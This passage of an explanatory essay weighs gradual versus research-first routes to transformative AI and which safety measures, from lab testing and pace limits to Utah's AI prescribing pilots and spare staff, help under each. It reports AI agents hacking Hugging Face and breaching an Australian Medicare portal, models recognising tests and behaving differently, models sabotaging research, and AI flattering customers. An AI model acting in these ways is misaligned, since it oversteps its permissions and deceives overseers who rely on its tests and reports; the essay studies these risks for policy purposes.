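Companies and governments want AI that serves them, so they have a reason to fix AI that doesn't. Davidson points out that leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, which should make it easier for them to agree on limits.

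Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Systems trustworthy enough to make progress would help build better-aligned successors. If the systems were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an AI takeover rather than a gradual loss of influence.

But an AI that works well for an institution can still be bad for the people who deal with it. A tax office's AI might collect exactly what the law requires and be impossible for an ordinary taxpayer to argue with. The officials in charge could approve its decisions without understanding them, especially since limited attention already restricts how much AI work people can check.

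Customers may not demand honest AI either. To make the opposing case as strong as possible, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' models. Many customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. Some still want honest AI, but they tend to start fewer AI companies and use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected, though still less worrying than AI that seeks power.

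### Whether voters would fight back

Gradual change gives people time to learn what is going wrong, and mass unemployment would give them a powerful reason to act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual catastrophe leave out this response almost entirely. In these accounts, feedback loops only make things worse, and society slides towards disaster without much opposition.

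Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Countries would also respond differently, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

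People might even act before AI can replace them. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does. A prediction about AI could have the opposite effect, by frightening people into preventing what it predicts. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

This exposes a gap in premise 5 and makes a smooth slide into powerlessness much less likely. But resistance could still fail, as it did when the Luddites tried to stop the power loom. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so late resistance may have little effect. Resistance could well come late, because firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave give the public few layoffs to protest. Christiano also expected popular pressure for reform, but he thought that much of it would be poorly aimed and that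 countries that slowed AI down would fall behind.

Conflict could itself also be dangerous, because a shock of this kind sets off the chain of failures in Christiano's second story. Jedlička accepts that people could gradually lose influence for a long time before unrest broke out, and that an AI takeover attempt is still possible.

### A bank hands over its lending

Premise 5 depends on sensible decisions becoming hard to undo. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers, who can each assess 200 small-business applications a year, and it hands their work to AI in stages.

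| What AI does | Why the bank agrees | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises applications | Officers save time | Officers ignore the summaries |
| Recommends a decision, which an officer makes | Fewer loans go bad | Officers decide unaided, as they did last year |
| Decides on most loans alone, while the bank stops replacing officers who leave | Costs fall and applicants get answers in minutes | The bank hires and trains new officers |
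| Sets the lending rules and revises them as repayments come in | It finds patterns that officers miss | The bank writes rules people can apply, and loses customers to faster rivals |
| Deals with AI used by borrowers, rival banks and the regulator | People can't keep up | All of them change together |

Going back becomes disruptive at the third stage because of the staffing decision. The bank could revoke the AI's authority to approve loans in an afternoon. But if 15 percent of the officers leave each year, only 44 are left after five years. Suppose cheaper lending has meanwhile tripled applications from 20,000 to 60,000 a year. The remaining officers could assess only 8,800 of them by hand. The directors could still legally switch the AI off, but more than 50,000 applicants a year would then go without an answer.

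*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as a general problem in which an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system but have no workable alternative to it. Backup systems and staff who stay in practice would make it easier to switch the system off. But they cost money, and a rival that does without them can offer cheaper loans.

Human skills also fade. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which human ability collapses once AI passes a certain level, and recovery is extremely slow. The model was inspired by bacteria that lost most of their genes because their hosts did the work for them. It is theoretical, and loan officers could probably relearn their job much faster than bacteria regain genes. But they would need teachers, and the people who knew how to lend without AI might have retired.

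The bank also has Christiano's measurement problem. Its AI learns from repayments, so it scores a loan to a thriving bakery the same as a loan to an owner who has to sell the family home to repay it. If automated firms repay most reliably, the AI may gradually shift credit towards them and away from businesses that employ people. The bank could defend each of those loans, but together they would help build something like Critch's production web.

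One bank like this is not a catastrophe, because its customers can go elsewhere. The situation is much more serious if the other banks, the courts, the tax office and the food distributors have all done the same, since none of them would have spare staff to lend. Going back would then be very disruptive, but not necessarily impossible. In 2020 governments shut down large parts of their economies to slow a pandemic, although that danger was obvious, and in the gradual accounts the danger may never be. The claim that people couldn't go back is therefore the weakest part of the argument, but a society could still stay on the same path for a very long time because leaving it would be so disruptive.

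### When there is little time

In the research-first account, the danger is instead that very little time may pass between AI too weak to do serious harm and AI strong enough to take control. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to test a new model for signs that it would evade oversight and to fix any problems. The laboratory can keep up with one major advance a year. But if automated research produces an advance of the same size every two months, three more will have arrived by the time the laboratory finishes with the first. The model may also be helping to design its successors while it is being tested.

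Christiano thinks a fast takeoff would involve the same basic problems, but inside a laboratory instead of across the world. A handful of people there could halt the work if they noticed the problems in time. In a gradual takeoff, millions of people would have years to notice, but none of them would be in charge, and each warning sign would have an innocent explanation.

The two dangers can also combine. The imaginary bank took years to trust a fairly modest AI with its lending. If a laboratory's automated research then produced a far more capable model, the bank might install it as a routine update and give it all the authority the earlier models had. The new model would then have access to the financial system without having to break in. Governments would also find it harder to order the models shut down if that would stop lending, payments and deliveries.

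How likely this is depends on whether broad automation or a sharp speedup in AI research comes first. If research speeds up sharply in 2027 or 2028, most firms will have handed very little over to AI and society could still manage without the newest models, so the danger would be mainly in the laboratories. If broad automation comes first, a later speedup would reach a society that already depended on AI. If the speedup came early but left people in control, they could still lose their influence gradually afterwards. Faster research might help at that stage by solving the remaining alignment problems, as Davidson hopes, but it wouldn't protect people from owners and officials who no longer needed them.

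## Which safety measures depend on the answer

Proposals for making AI safer usually rest on a guess about where the danger will come from. Testing a model before a laboratory's own staff use it makes most sense if the danger would start inside the laboratory, while licensing rules for AI doctors make most sense if it would come from giving AI more and more ordinary work. Since nobody knows which guess is right, it helps to ask what each measure would achieve if the guess behind it were wrong.

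### Testing, reporting and security in laboratories

A company that tests a model only before selling it assumes the model can't do much harm until customers have it. On the research-first account, testing at that point is too late, because the model may already have spent weeks writing code for its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the company, with roughly an employee's access, and check that its safeguards work as described.

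If transformative AI arrives through gradual commercial automation, these tests would still find faults before customers did. But they would detect little of the harm in Critch's scenario of automated firms, because that harm comes from how the firms compete. A single breakthrough would make testing more important but less reliable, since people write tests for the failures they already know about. Even current models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in them, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, so test results may make a model look safer than it is.

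Chan and colleagues are mainly interested in what companies should report about the automation of their own research. They propose 14 measures, including:

- the share of research spending that goes on computing power
- how researchers divide their time
- which actions AI may take without a person's approval
- how often a company's monitoring catches a model that testers have told to sabotage an experiment
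- how often models really do try to subvert the research

Several of these track what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose AI writes 1,000 pieces of research code a week that a person ought to check, and the staff check 900. A year later AI writes 3,000, and better tools let the same staff check 1,800. The staff now check twice as much, but the number of unchecked pieces has risen from 100 to 1,200.

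They also want companies to record whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up other AI research. AI may speed up safety research less, because safety is harder to measure. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so governments could collect them in confidence and publish only industry totals.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues set no level at which automation becomes excessive, so the weakness of their scheme is that its figures don't show when to stop. Anthropic publishes some figures of this kind, but it hasn't proposed thresholds that would trigger limits either. The paper also objects that catching a saboteur is different from understanding the research. A laboratory's monitoring could pass every sabotage test even if its staff had only a vague idea of how the newest model worked.

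Reporting is a small burden if the research-first account is wrong, and the reports would help to show that. They would give hardly any warning of a single discovery, because a laboratory's figures could look normal until the week of the discovery.

Security rests on the assumption that a trained model is the thing worth stealing. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so one theft could erase a lead that a company was counting on to slow down safely. Security also matters if AI arrives through broad automation, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards and ignore every rule about its use. It would do less to contain a discovery, because an employee can leave with the ideas without copying anything. Greenblatt estimated that 30 pages could explain the core of a modern language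 model.

### Limits on pace

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that training produces. No incident prompted the delay, according to a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

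Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial". In the AI Futures Project's model, the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic let its other research continue, so its researchers can keep improving algorithms in the meantime, and the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November.

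Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable AI. The AI Futures Project expects this to achieve more, even though it looks like a smaller concession, because it would interrupt the research loop once in every generation. The project estimates that keeping to the wait throughout takeoff would delay AI that matches the best human researchers by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. That would delay the two milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, but these estimates have wide uncertainty and rest on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

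Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level, so waiting 14 days at each generation would total 84 days. The AI Futures Project's figures are even lower, presumably because older models keep doing research during each wait.

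Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much delay would be enough. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants the government to block models that pass certain capability thresholds when safety and security haven't kept up. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The United States leads China by far less than that, so a slowdown of that length would need an international agreement. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate the agreement. In July the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

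Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so modelling takeoff more carefully can't settle the dispute. But on any view, a delay of 2 or 3 days achieves almost nothing by itself. If Anthropic's pause turns out to be worthwhile, it will be because of the security work done during those six weeks, or because the company has practised stopping.

All of these estimates also come from a model in which automated research drives progress. If the broad-automation account is right, slowing AI research would delay useful products but do little about the abilities firms already use to automate work. A limit on large training runs wouldn't affect the small group Byrnes describes if they needed only the computing power of a gaming graphics card.

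### Liability and rules for each industry

Measures at the point of use depend on harm coming in small amounts, from particular uses of AI, to people who can complain about it. Liability makes a company pay for the harm its AI does, which gives it a reason to prevent more. Sector rules set conditions for using AI in medicine, lending or transport. Incident reporting lets other users hear about a fault before they run into it. Staged handover gives AI more authority only as it builds a track record.

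Narayanan and Kapoor think existing rules of this kind already slow AI down a great deal in high-stakes work, citing the FDA's regulation of medical devices as an example. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, and its first counterexample is an untested update that a hugely influential website had just released. The two sides are partly talking about different products. A hospital has to satisfy a regulator before it installs a new diagnostic device, but a website can usually add a chatbot without doing so, even though the website may reach far more people.

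These measures would do little against a danger that began inside a laboratory, because a model that only researchers use makes no decisions about patients or borrowers. Compensation is also limited by how much a developer can pay. Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash after its share sale, which would cover the harm from a great many bad prescriptions but not from the collapse of a country's payment system.

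### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has one of the clearest examples of handing tasks to AI in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for one product for a limited time, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2026 the state added three health pilots, which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists as prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne.

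The acne pilot uses an AI from Nolla Health, which can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

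If the doctors find no serious mistakes among the first 500 patients, Utah could be 95 percent confident that the AI makes serious mistakes less than about 0.6 percent of the time, assuming each patient has one prescription and the doctors never overlook a mistake. A rate just under 0.6 percent would still mean nearly 600 serious mistakes among 100,000 patients. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 61 percent chance of no serious mistakes among the first 500 patients.

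The weekly sample is meant to catch what the early reviews miss. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10 percent. If an AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and got one seriously wrong, doctors checking at that rate would see about one in ten of those mistakes. That is probably fine for acne cream, but it would be reckless for a drug that can kill someone in a single dose.

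In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend the renewals pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state declined. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the AI passes unclear cases to a doctor and that patients and pharmacists can ask for a human review. Both safeguards work only when someone, or the AI itself, suspects a problem. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected more broadly in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that designs like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

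That is true, and it is the purpose of a staged handover, since having a doctor review every case forever would save very little time. It matters more whether the state can take the authority back, and the acne pilot is quite well designed for this. Under the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the relief ends after twelve months unless Utah extends it, and patients who suffer physical harm keep their legal remedies. People outside the companies will also evaluate the new pilots, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

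Staged handover assumes that the AI treating the 5,000th patient is essentially the one that treated the first 500. If Nolla installed a much stronger model as an update, the old model's record would be weak evidence of how the new one would perform. Staged handover can protect against a sudden jump in ability only if the patient count restarts from zero whenever the model changes substantially.

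### Ownership, taxes and spare staff

Some measures are meant to stop people from gradually losing influence as institutions need them less. These measures assume that AI will take over much of ordinary work while developers keep it under control.

Taxes are the simplest measure. In the earlier example, tax revenue fell from 24 to 21 percent of national income when wages fell from 60 to 40 percent of it. Raising the tax on income from capital from 15 to 20 percent would bring revenue back to 24 percent. A country could also own some of the capital. In the same example, a public fund that held a tenth of all capital would receive 6 percent of national income. In an economy the size of America's today, that would be roughly $6,000 a year for each adult.

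Both protect people's incomes better than their influence, since a government that no longer needed its citizens could cancel the payments. Shares in people's own names would be somewhat harder to take away.

If AI research takes off first, money and power could gather in one or two companies before any fund had bought a stake, so taxes and ownership rules would need to be law beforehand. The AI Futures Project's July proposal would spread power across more companies and countries. That makes it harder for anyone to seize control, but it also makes it harder to limit the pace of development, because five companies can agree to slow down more easily than fifty.

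The other measure is to keep enough trained people to take work back from AI. The imaginary bank that handed its lending to AI has only 44 loan officers left for 60,000 applications a year. Suppose a rule made every bank keep enough officers to handle a fifth of its applications by hand. At 200 applications a year each, this bank would need 60 officers, 16 more than it has. If each officer cost $100,000 a year, the extra 16 would add about $27 per application. The 60 officers could assess a random fifth of the applications, which would keep them in practice and show how often the AI was wrong.

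The money would be partly wasted if AI never took over much work. But the spare staff would also help if the research-first account is right, because they would make it easier for a government to order a dangerous model shut down.

### Learning from small failures

The usual argument for preferring a gradual arrival is that society can learn from small failures before it faces large ones. This worked fairly well for aircraft and medicines. For it to work with AI, people have to notice the failures and tell others about them, the failures have to resemble the later, more serious ones, and companies have to fix the cause even when that costs them money.

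Companies don't always notice when training goes wrong. OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company discovered this only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Without that incident, the training might have continued the same way for much longer.

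Reporting can also be slow. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A society should want to learn from small failures like this one, but for three months the people responsible for the portal couldn't. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by almost 70 percent in three, so the agent would already have been outdated when the government learned of the breach.

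How much early failures resemble later ones depends on how transformative AI arrives. If AI takes over ordinary work gradually, the mistakes of an AI that prescribes acne treatments should be a good guide to those of an AI that treats eczema. A breach by an overeager agent is a much poorer guide to the behavior of a model that deliberately hides what it is doing, and failures of today's models might be of very little use in predicting those of a system that learned in a completely new way. The slow loss of human influence may not produce anything that people would call a failure until late in the process.

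A little evidence on commercial pressure is encouraging. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its training delay, so investors don't always punish caution. Amodei says that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices when recruits mention them as a reason for choosing Anthropic. But shares rise for many reasons, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay sets progress back by only a few days, so it doesn't show what a company would do if the fix took a year.

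A rough calculation shows how much gradual arrival helps. Suppose each of the four conditions holds 80 percent of the time, so a given failure leads to a proper fix about 41 percent of the time. The chance that at least one failure leads to a fix is then 93 percent if there are five similar failures before a catastrophe, and 65 percent if there are two. If each condition holds only 60 percent of the time, those chances fall to 50 and 24 percent.

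So a gradual arrival helps, mainly by giving people more attempts. The calculation is too optimistic, though, because it treats the failures as independent. A company that hides one incident will probably hide the next, and extra attempts don't help much if the same thing goes wrong every time. Prompt reporting therefore helps more than a slow arrival with poor reporting, and governments can start improving reporting now. Reports would have to cover incidents inside laboratories too, since both OpenAI cases began with the company's own agents.

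### Current American proposals

The main federal policy so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The Accord fits the research-first account best, because auditors inside a company could see a model that the public can't. Its obvious weakness on that account is that a company could drop a voluntary commitment just when its automated research became valuable.

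Three proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They differ in where they expect the danger:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This assumes that the serious risk begins with release, as it does on the broad-automation account.
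- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend heavily on how the regulator used its powers.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Both provisions fit the research-first account. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which fits the broad-automation one and would suit cases like the Medicare breach.

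The SAFE AI draft covers more of the possibilities than the others, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The draft's measures suit a research-first arrival, but on that forecast most of them would start too late. Congress could let the evaluators start sooner, because they need much less preparation than a new system for measuring and limiting capabilities.

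### The measures compared

The last column of the table shows whether each measure would reduce some danger on all three accounts. A measure marked "no" can still be worthwhile. For example, limits on pace would do little on two of the accounts, but anyone who thinks the research-first account is even fairly likely has good reason to want them, provided they last much longer than 14 days.

| Measure | Broad automation | Research-first | Single discovery | Worth having under all? |
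|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before internal use | Finds faults before customers do | Finds them before the model helps build its successor | Vital, but may miss new kinds of failure | Yes |
| Reporting how much AI research is automated | Shows that research isn't running ahead | Gives outsiders their best warning | Gives almost no warning | No, but cheap |
| Security | Keeps models from people who ignore the rules | Protects the time a lead would buy | Protects models better than ideas | Yes |
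| Limits on the pace of research | Delay products more than dangers | Buy time, if they are long enough | A small group could avoid them | No |
| Liability and sector rules | Prevent and compensate for everyday harm | Don't reach models in internal use | Probably come too late | No |
| Prompt incident reporting | Offers many chances to learn | Offers a few | Spreads news of the first odd behaviour | Yes, if it covers laboratories |
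| Staged handover | Limits the damage from each mistake | Stops a new model inheriting an old one's authority | Does the same | Yes, if each new model starts again |
| Public ownership and taxes on capital | Spread the income from AI | Must be law before the money concentrates | Must be law before the discovery | No |
| Staff who can take work back | Keep handovers reversible | Make it practical to shut a model down | Do the same | Yes |
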